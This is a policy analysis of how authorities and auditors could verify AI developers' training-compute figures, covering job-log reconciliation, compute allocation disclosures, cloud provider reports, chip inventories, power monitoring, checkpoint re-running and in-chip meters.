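The job log lists 66.2 million chip-hours under pre-training. The chips spent 2.5 million of those waiting for the run to restart after a failure, which leaves 63.7 million chip-hours of training.

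The auditor needs the utilisation to turn these hours into FLOP. They should measure it by loading a checkpoint, running the original configuration on the cluster for a few hours and recording the speed. The developer's own percentage is a poor choice, because the developer probably derived it from the token count that the auditor wants to check. Suppose each chip processes about 94 tokens per second in this test, which is 39.6% of its peak speed.

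| Step | Calculation | Result (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| From the chips | 63.7 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.396 | 9.08 |
| From the model and its data | 6 × 700 billion × 20.7 trillion | 8.69 |
| Mismatch | 9.08 − 8.69 | 0.39 |
| Repeated training | 6 × 700 billion × 0.8 trillion | 0.34 |
| Still unexplained | 0.39 − 0.34 | 0.05 |

The two results differ by about 4%. The checkpoints show that most of this gap arose when the developer went back to an earlier copy of the model and discarded a little over three days of training, or 0.8 trillion tokens. The remaining 0.6% or so could easily come from small changes in speed during the run.

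Under the European Commission's reasoning on failed runs, the developer can exclude the discarded work, so the pre-training figure should be 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Adding the 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning gives a total of 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP, which is still above the American threshold.

If the invoices show that the developer paid $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, it bought 70 million chip-hours. That is 3.8 million more than the pre-training job used, or about five days on the whole cluster. The job log should show how the extra hours were used, for example on tests before the run started.

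Reinforcement learning is harder to reconcile because the chips generate text as well as train on it. Sixty days on the full cluster is 43.2 million chip-hours. The reported 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore implies utilisation of about 15%, within the 5 to 20% that Denain and Wu assume for this stage. The auditor can also check the number of tokens generated. If the model trained once on everything it generated, each token took 8 operations per parameter (2 to generate and 6 to train), so the logs should show about 4 trillion tokens.

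A mismatch of more than 5% should require a written explanation. The Frontier Model Forum sets the same limit for shortcuts in the calculation, and an auditor with complete records has less excuse for error than a developer making a forecast. If the mismatch exceeds 30%, the Commission's margin for estimates, the developer should recalculate the figure before anyone relies on it. Near a legal threshold, even a small mismatch matters because the two figures may fall on either side of it. If the threshold were 10^26, and theауditor calculated 1.01 × 10^26 from the chips and 9.9 × 10^25 from the tokens, the auditor would have to find the cause of the 2% difference.

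### Verified disclosures for a whole company

Writing on behalf of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals, Lifland (2026) proposes a different kind of audit in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Companies would regularly report how they divide their compute among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Third-party auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland would like the public to see the results but does not consider that essential.

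The audit's purpose is "pacing", which means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability. Lifland argues that almost any form of pacing short of switching off the chips needs such an audit. For example, if developers need approval before a training run, someone has to check that none of their data centres is training a model without it. If they have to wait before using a new model internally, someone has to check that no internal job is running it.

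Lifland wants to measure the whole company rather than individual runs because of what he calls a "software overhang". If a rule only delayed training runs, researchers could keep finding better methods in the meantime. Progress might then come in a sudden burst when the next run was allowed, or the methods might leak to others first. He rates his confidence in these arguments as medium.

This kind of audit has to establish that the compute the auditors can see goes to the stated uses, and that the company has no other compute they cannot see. Logs are good evidence of how the visible compute is used, but to rule out hidden compute, an auditor also needs a count of the company's chips.

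### How Dean and Larsen would log and sort the work

A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a procedure in four steps.

In the first step, the company builds a database of everything its chips do. Every entry gives the chip type, the time and the number of chip-hours. The other details depend on the type of work:

| Type of work | Who is responsible | Model | Data | Links to other work |
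|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | – | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Customer's access key | Recorded | Number of tokens | Whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Internal access key | Recorded | Number of tokens | Whether the output feeds into training, and any research jobs it launched |
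| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Recorded | Number of tokens | The work it monitors |

One example entry lists a research job of 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, with the name of the training script and the dataset. For the other three types of work, the company also keeps a transcript, unless it has promised a customer not to store any data.

In the second step, the company adds up its compute. It first converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. If it converted by peak speed, 1,000 hours on a B300 would count as about 2,250 H100-hours. It then uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the work into "capabilities" and everything else. Capabilities work is anything that makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. Finally, the company estimates how much compute sat idle, including spare chips, downtime and new equipment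 not yet in use.

Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition of capabilities work, but they think this is acceptable as long as a company can't use the other categories to make large capability gains. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* was more doubtful. It called the line between safety and capabilities research very difficult for a regulator to draw, because companies know more about their own work and most research probably mixes the two. It preferred requiring companies to publish the results and most of the code of their safety research, so that any capabilities work done as part of that research would also help their competitors.

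The company ends up with a set of shares. Dean and Larsen give one invented example without pacing and another in which the company has moved compute away from capabilities:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers, output not used for training | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, output used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
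| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first example is fairly close to Anthropic's accounts. Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, and serving paying customers took at most 27%. An auditor could compare such accounts with the logs, though the shares might not match exactly because some chips cost more per hour than others.

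In the third step, the company publishes its compute shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, chip conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it classified as not capabilities work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

A sample of 30 works well for finding large mistakes. If the company had misclassified 10% of the compute in this group, the sample would include at least one of the affected projects 96% of the time. If it had misclassified 2%, the chance would be only 45%. Even then, a reader would have to recognise the mistake from a short description.

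Dean and Larsen want companies to put these disclosures where a false statement has consequences. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later moving to financial reports or a dedicated law. They expect executives to check the numbers more carefully if they could be punished for getting them wrong.

In the fourth step, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong incentives to misreport. They argue that additional measures could keep the audit's error to about 6%, even with those incentives.

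The 6% comes from an argument about how the system should work, not from a trial audit. The figure holds only if the additional measures are in place and auditors know about nearly all of the company's chips, convert between chip types correctly and agree on what counts as capabilities work. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

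The size of the error also depends on what the 6% is a percentage of. Larsen and Dean discuss a 15% cap on the share of compute for capabilities work, which they roughly estimate would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year if it started in January 2027. If the error is 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reports 15% could be using from 9 to 21%. If it is 6% of the reported share, the range is only 14 to 16%. A regulator could enforce the cap with the smaller error but would struggle with the larger one.

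### From a company's shares to one model's total

Even a perfect set of shares doesn't show how much compute went into any one model. A company with 500,000 chips, about as many as Josh You estimated for OpenAI at the start of 2025, has 168 million chip-hours in two weeks. The pre-training run in the worked example, with its 30,000 chips, would use 10 million of them, or 6%. An error of 6% of the company's compute over those two weeks could therefore conceal an entire run above the EU threshold.

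To get a model's total from the same database, a company would have to add several things:

- **The model.** Research entries record code and datasets but not the model. Each one would need to name the model it trained and the checkpoint it started from.
- **The operations.** The database would also need to record each job's utilisation, so that the auditor can turn chip-hours into FLOP.
- **The counting rule.** The capabilities category includes experiments that the EU leaves out. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests might fall outside that category, but the EU counts it.
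- **The destination of generated data.** The database records whether a model's output feeds into training, but the auditor needs to know which model trained on it.
- **A running total.** Each disclosure covers two weeks, whereas the compute for a model builds up over months.

None of these additions requires a separate system. An auditor can already follow the links between jobs from an agent to the training jobs it launched. The counting rule is probably the hardest part, since someone has to decide what each job was for. But that is easier for one model than for a whole company, because a few large jobs make up most of one model's total.

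### Who could do the work

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. If these follow the general approach of California's law, they will focus on whether a company follows its safety framework, not on FLOP counts. But an auditor has to know which models were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to know which ones the law covers. Annual audits suit figures for completed runs, but an audit may come up to a year after a run ends, so the developer must keep its logs and checkpoints at least that long.

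Two bills introduced in California in 2025 dealt with who may audit. SB 813 would let the state approve private organisations to certify developers' safety measures. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give the public a way to report misconduct. A register would help an authority find a qualified auditor, but the authority would still have to specify which records the auditor must compare.

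Evaluators who work inside a company could check figures much sooner. In December 2026, thezvi mentioned in *AI #197* that OpenAI had announced it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. An evaluator who could read the job log every week would notice within days that a run had been extended. But the evaluator's contract would have to cover compute records. Sam McCandlish did not mention training compute when describing the access METR had for its November examination of Anthropic's progress.

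Few organisations have the skills and the trust for this work. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast episode from September 2026, had a segment on METR's "monopoly on trust". But an accounting firm can compare invoices with a job log, so a compute audit needs a specialist mainly to measure utilisation and judge which work counts.

### Secrecy, cost and trust

An auditor would see the training configuration and the token count but would not have to pass them on to the authority. Developers will object that even the auditor should not see these details, which show how they build their models and which they consider their most valuable secrets. For a single model, the report to the authority could consist of the corrected total, the counting rule and the size of any unexplained mismatch.

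*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments develop systems for confidential reporting of company-wide figures, perhaps with totals for the whole industry. It also suggests that companies could share sensitive measures only with auditors or key officials. This would protect individual companies but would not let outsiders check each one.

Customer confidentiality is a smaller problem for auditing a model's total than for auditing the company-wide shares. If a company keeps no transcripts for some customers, an auditor can't see what they used the model for, but can still work out the compute from the number of tokens. That compute counts towards a model's training only if the output becomes training data.

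Auditing a single run has a modest cost. Chan and colleagues think companies can track the distribution of compute relatively easily, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that many large companies already have substantial systems for tracking it. Measuring utilisation on the full cluster for three hours would take 90,000 chip-hours, or about $180,000 at $2 each, compared with about $130 million for the pre-training run.

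Sorting all of a company's work every two weeks would cost much more, because that work includes a very large number of small jobs. CSET also points out that compute accounting has no generally accepted standard. Without one, two auditors could get different totals from the same log.

Auditors may also go easy on a company that pays and can replace them. California's proposal for the state to assign evaluations would weaken that incentive, and the authority could pay the auditors from a fee on developers. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews with whistleblowers, legal protection for them and harsh penalties might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute, although it prefers auditors with about as much access as a privileged employee. Whistleblowers would be less useful for checking a FLOP total, because few people would notice that a figure was 10% too low, though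 an engineer would probably know about an unreported training run.

The most serious objection is that nearly all of these records come from the developer. Comparing them makes honest mistakes easy to find. It also makes a false total harder to maintain, because the logs, checkpoints and invoices would all have to match it. The auditor can strengthen the check by reading the logs directly instead of accepting a summary, and by getting copies of invoices from the cloud company. But if the developer trained a model on chips that appear in none of the records it provides, those records could still be fully consistent with one another.

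## Checks that do not rely on the developer's records

An authority can check a developer's compute figure for a large training run against evidence from cloud companies, chip makers and electricity meters. As of April 2026, governments made little use of such evidence. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on compute figures from developers, and none had an independent technical way to verify them.

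Ansari rates 20 hardware measures by readiness. "Currently deployable" measures have working systems or prototypes, "near-term" measures need only engineering work, "requires R&D" measures are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" measures are ones that nobody has a clear way to build. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives estimates for two checks that Ansari does not rate separately.

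| Check | What it measures | What it can support | When the answer comes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider reports | Chip-hours each customer used | An upper limit, or a completed figure if utilisation is known | Days to six months | Currently deployable |
| Chip inventories | Number, type and location of chips | An upper limit | Before a run | Inspections currently deployable, registries and location software near-term |
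| Power meters | A site's electricity use | Whether training is happening, and a weak upper limit | Seconds to a day | Currently deployable for rough checks, near-term for identifying AI work |
| Satellite images | Construction of large sites | Whether a site exists | Often before a run | Less than a year (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Compute accounting | Chip use that no declared work explains | An upper limit on undeclared work | End of each accounting period | Less than a year (Scher and Thiergart) |
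| Re-running samples | Whether declared training steps took place | A completed figure | During or soon after a run | Requires R&D |
| Meters in chips | Operations behind each result | A completed figure | Continuously | Requires R&D |

None of these checks can confirm a planned figure. The ratings also describe the technology rather than its use by authorities, so a check rated "currently deployable" may not be in use anywhere.

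### Reports from cloud providers and data-centre operators

The closest precedent is President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. According to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, the order called on anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. This included companies that trained models on their own chips, which a rule for cloud providers alone would not have covered.

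The reporting duty applied to computing clusters with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would have raised the network threshold to 300 gigabits per second, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

Ansari considers the order proof that this kind of reporting is practical, but accepts that nobody tested its accuracy against companies trying to mislead the government. Even with that caveat, the assessment seems generous, because President Trump revoked the order before regular reporting had started. The threshold was also high. The 30,000-chip cluster in the worked example trains a model above 10^26 FLOP, yet its peak speed of 3 × 10^19 operations per second is less than a third of the threshold.

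A cluster report gives total capacity, so an authority that wants a figure for one developer needs to know how much computing each customer used. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that cloud providers calculate that use in FLOP and report it twice a year. Their proposal is meant for export controls, in case the United States limits how much computing foreign cloud companies may sell to certain customers. The calculation is the same as the European Commission's hardware formula.

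The provider can take the chip-hours from its bills but may have to assume the utilisation. In the worked example, pre-training took 66.2 million chip-hours. The provider would report 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP if it assumed 30% utilisation and 1.2 × 10^26 if it assumed 50%, and only the second figure is above the American threshold. An authority should therefore ask for the chip-hours as well as the FLOP figure.

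Twice a year is also too slow to affect most runs. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim for faster checks, in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold. At 40% utilisation, reaching half of the EU threshold takes about 3.5 million chip-hours, so a customer running 30,000 chips would trigger a warning set at that level on the fifth day.

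Before a run, a provider can report only the developer's reservation. If a developer reserves 30,000 chips for 80 days, the run cannot use more than 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP at 16-bit peak speed unless the developer gets more chips or time. The planned 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP is within that limit, but so is a total twice as high.

The authority also has to trust the provider, which may want to protect a large customer or may have invested in it. A developer that owns its data centre is its own provider. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) therefore suggests that auditors receive detailed but anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres, which inspectors could later compare with what they find on site. He also mentions a proposal to send test messages to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't answer in time might be busy with an unreported run.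 The test wouldn't show the auditor the content of the work.

All of these checks become weaker when a developer spreads training over many sites or providers, because none of them sees the whole run.

### Chip inventories and the ceiling for one site

Inspectors can count chips without knowing what the chips are used for. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors check the serial numbers of a random sample against an inventory and against the records of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls. But those records show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many are at a site today. Only foreign data centres with a special authorisation have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

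Checking serial numbers alone is not enough. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly put manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers on dummy servers to replace real servers that had already left. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should verify who is showing them around, look for tampered stickers and make sure the equipment works.

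Between visits, software could confirm roughly where each chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer correctly, then measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Nvidia is developing such a system and will reportedly introduce it with its Blackwell chips. In March 2026, a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips.

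These checks work only if the chip keeps its identifying key secret and nobody tampers with the servers that measure the delay. They also can't find a chip that is still in a warehouse and not connected to a network.

From a reliable inventory, an authority can calculate a ceiling for a site. Take a site with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, and the 152 days between the start of pre-training and the end of reinforcement learning in the worked example:

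100,000 × 10^15 × 13.1 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

If the developer in the worked example had used 30,000 of these chips, its model's audited total of 1.10 × 10^26 FLOP would be only 8% of the ceiling, so almost twelve models of that size would fit under it. Even a ceiling for those 30,000 chips alone would be 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three times the model's total. If the developer could train with 8-bit numbers, the authority would have to double both ceilings.

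The site's actual output could be almost anything below the ceiling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, notes that utilisation varies from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware. For this site, that means about 10^25 to more than 10^27 FLOP, a range that includes both legal thresholds.

The ceiling is more useful for ruling out small sites. With 1,000 chips of the same kind, a site would need at least 116 days at full 16-bit speed to reach 10^25 FLOP. An authority could therefore ignore it for three months, provided the chip count is right and the chips can't run faster at lower precision.

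### Power use and satellite images

Satellites can photograph the construction of data centres and power lines without anyone's permission. Scher and Thiergart think authorities could use such images almost immediately, but the images are unlikely to show whether a data centre is for AI. Other industrial buildings can look similar to data centres, although a data centre's cooling equipment may distinguish it. From images taken during construction, an authority can learn that large new capacity is coming, but not which model the owner will train there.

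Electricity use is a better sign that training is under way. In April, Ansari could find no published study of how often power monitoring mistakes other work for training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham gave a first answer in October 2026 in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Chips training a model together go through each training step at the same time, so the site's power use has a rhythm. The researchers' method tracks that rhythm even when its speed drifts.

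On simulated data, the method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings a second. The most effective disguise tested hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale tests of the disguise, the operator also needed about two to four times as much compute to train an equally good model.

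Measurements closer to the chips can detect training faster. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current to chips for 23.4 hours and trained a detector to recognise permitted work, such as answering users. When an operator alternated permitted work with forbidden training, the detector noticed after a median of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, which is manageable for one machine but could overwhelm an inspector watching thousands. The method also requires a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator trains a model during that recording, the detector may treat later training as normal.

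Neither study turns electricity into a FLOP total, which is much harder because the energy per operation depends on how many bits each number has, the numbers' values and the chip's voltage. A site can use the same amount of energy for a few energy-intensive operations or for many that each use little. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, conclude from measurements on A100 chips that power readings alone place only a weak limit on hidden computation. The limit becomes much tighter if the inspector can also re-run the declared work and measure its energy use.

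### Compute accounting across a whole site

Compute accounting compares everything a site's chips did with the work the operator has declared. If the declared work accounts for nearly all of the chip time, too little is left for another large training run. The inspector has to verify the declared work separately, for example by re-running parts of it, because the declaration may be false. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 20% of its data centre for training and 80% for serving users, but is using all of it to train one model.

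Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare a developer's declared training with what its chips did. The first uses electricity meters on the servers to count active chip-hours, then compares the total with the number the declared training should have taken. The second estimates how many operations the chips performed and compares that with the number the training needed. The third checks whether the power use and data traffic match what the declared work would normally produce.

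With the chip-hour method, the result depends heavily on the utilisation the inspector assumes. In the worked example, the meters show 66.2 million active chip-hours for pre-training, and the developer declares the corrected figure of 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP:

| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours explained (millions) | Chip-hours left (millions) | Training that could fit in the rest (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
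| 40% | 60.4 | 5.8 | 8 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 48.3 | 17.9 | 3.2 × 10^25 |

At an assumed utilisation of 40%, close to what the auditor measured, the unexplained time is too short for a run above the EU threshold. At 50%, it is long enough for a run three times the threshold, although the developer has hidden nothing. Baker and colleagues want inspectors to assume a high utilisation so that an operator cannot gain hidden capacity by working more efficiently than expected. However, this makes an honest operator look suspicious if its utilisation is lower than assumed. The RAND paper suggests giving such operators technical help to become more efficient.

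Counting operations instead of hours creates a different problem, because it can make a correct declaration look too low. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a developer declares a training run at 10^25 FLOP, but an inspector who adds up the chips' operations finds 1.5 × 10^25. The extra 5 × 10^24 operations are recomputation, which legal counts leave out because it only saves memory.

A dishonest developer could attribute the same gap to recomputation and use those operations to train another model. Over two such runs, it could hide 10^25 FLOP of training, which equals the EU threshold. The inspector therefore needs to know how much recomputation the training code does. For a dense model, repeating the entire forward pass once adds 2 operations to the usual 6 per parameter per token. That would bring the chips' total to 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer in MIRI's example would still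 have to explain the remaining 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

An inspector could settle the question by running the declared code for a few minutes and counting its operations. Baker and colleagues also propose letting an agreement cap the ratio of operations the chips perform to operations the training needs. Banning recomputation would make the accounting simplest but training much less efficient.

Inspectors can clear part of a site without the developer's records if its chips can't take part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users' text questions, which needs little outside traffic. But training across groups would be too slow, because the chips would have to exchange far more data. If each chip ran at its peak of 10^15 FLOP per second,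 one group alone would need about two and a half years to reach 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code.

### Re-running parts of a declared run

An authority can test a declared training run by repeating small parts of it. *SciCheck* (2026) describes one way to do this. The developer divides the run into segments of a fixed number of steps and saves a checkpoint at each boundary. It then records a hash of the checkpoints, a short digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered them. The segments to check are chosen at random only after the hash is recorded, so the developer can't prepare just those.

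The verifier loads the checkpoint from the start of a training segment, trains on the declared data and compares the result with the checkpoint from the end. If the developer used other data or never did the training, the two should not match. A match supports the declared model size and amount of data, from which anyone can calculate the compute.

A small sample is usually enough to find large-scale cheating. If 5% of the segments were false, a random sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% were false, the verifier would need to check about 300 for the same chance.

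In the worked example, the 690,000 pre-training steps would divide into 6,900 segments of 100 steps. Repeating 60 segments would take about 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the original run's compute, or about three weeks on 1,000 chips at 40% utilisation. The verifier could spread this work over the run and finish soon after it ends.

Storage is a bigger burden. At 1.4 terabytes each, 6,900 checkpoints take up almost 10,000 terabytes, not counting the extra data needed to resume training. *SciCheck* reduces the storage needed by making the random draw after each pass through the training data and deleting the segments that aren't selected. A large language model may go through most of its data only once, so its developer would need to make draws more often.

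The repeated segments also won't match exactly, because chips round their results and small differences in the order of additions can change the last digits. According to *OVIG* (2026), exact repetition is difficult in training systems built for speed, so its method accepts differences within a tested range. If that range is too wide, a developer could hide real changes in it. Reinforcement learning is probably harder to repeat, because a tiny difference can change one word the model generates and then everything after it.

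The developer has to provide its code, data and weights, usually to a data centre that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart estimated that the method would take one to five years to develop. Even if it works, it can confirm only the run the developer declared, so an authority would still need compute accounting to rule out another run at the same site.

### Meters built into chips

Chips could count their own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that do this, but they are meant for finding software problems. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a company that wants to cheat.

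*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a stronger design, which puts a separate security processor next to each AI chip, inside a case that detects tampering. The processors record how much computation went into each intermediate result and send that record, or "receipt", to the next chip with the result. The receipts add up across the cluster, without counting any operation twice, to give the total computation that went into the finished model.

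This would come closest to what a compute law needs, since it provides a running total for one model instead of a limit for a whole site. But the processors would have to track data from outside. Otherwise, a developer could bring in results from an earlier run and leave out the compute behind them. The processors would also have to apply the legal counting rule, because a simple count of operations would include recomputation and miss the compute another company had used to generate private synthetic data elsewhere.

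In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that one version, with the processor added to existing chips, could probably be designed and tested in less than two years. In April 2026, Ansari still listed it as requiring R&D. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chip-based measures, and another four years before enough chips have them. Counting from the date of his paper, enough chips would have them between late 2031 and 2034.

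Ansari also finds that the most reliable of his 20 measures, which countries would need to check on each other, are the least developed. But an authority that checks companies under its own laws doesn't need to guard against foreign intelligence services. He argues that checks on companies only have to make cheating cost more than obeying the law. Provider reports and inspections may already come close to that, especially with large penalties.

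### Why nobody can verify a plan from outside

A planned figure describes what a developer intends to do with its chips, which could also be used for other work. Suppose a developer tells the European Commission that it plans a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, but has reserved 30,000 chips for 80 days. At 40% utilisation, those chips could perform nine times as much computation. The difference is a good reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that the plan is false, because the developer may want to use the rest of the time for experiments or for another model.

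Once training starts, the authority can compare chip use with the plan. If the whole cluster works on this model, the run will pass 9 × 10^24 FLOP on the ninth day. By day 20, the authority can be sure that the run no longer fits the plan, but it can't tell whether the developer lied or changed its mind on day eight, because the meter readings would be the same in both cases.

Employees may know more about a developer's plans than other checks reveal, and Baker and colleagues include whistleblowers and interviews among their six main approaches to verification. An internal budget for a much larger run than the developer reported would be strong evidence of a false report. But the budget would show only what the company expected at the time, and an honest plan can change the next day.

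An authority could instead make the planned figure a limit. Ansari describes proposals for chips that would stop after a permitted number of operations, so a developer that planned to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP would have to ask for permission to use more. Until such chips exist, an authority could write the limit into an approval and have the cloud provider warn it when the developer's chip-hours approach that limit.
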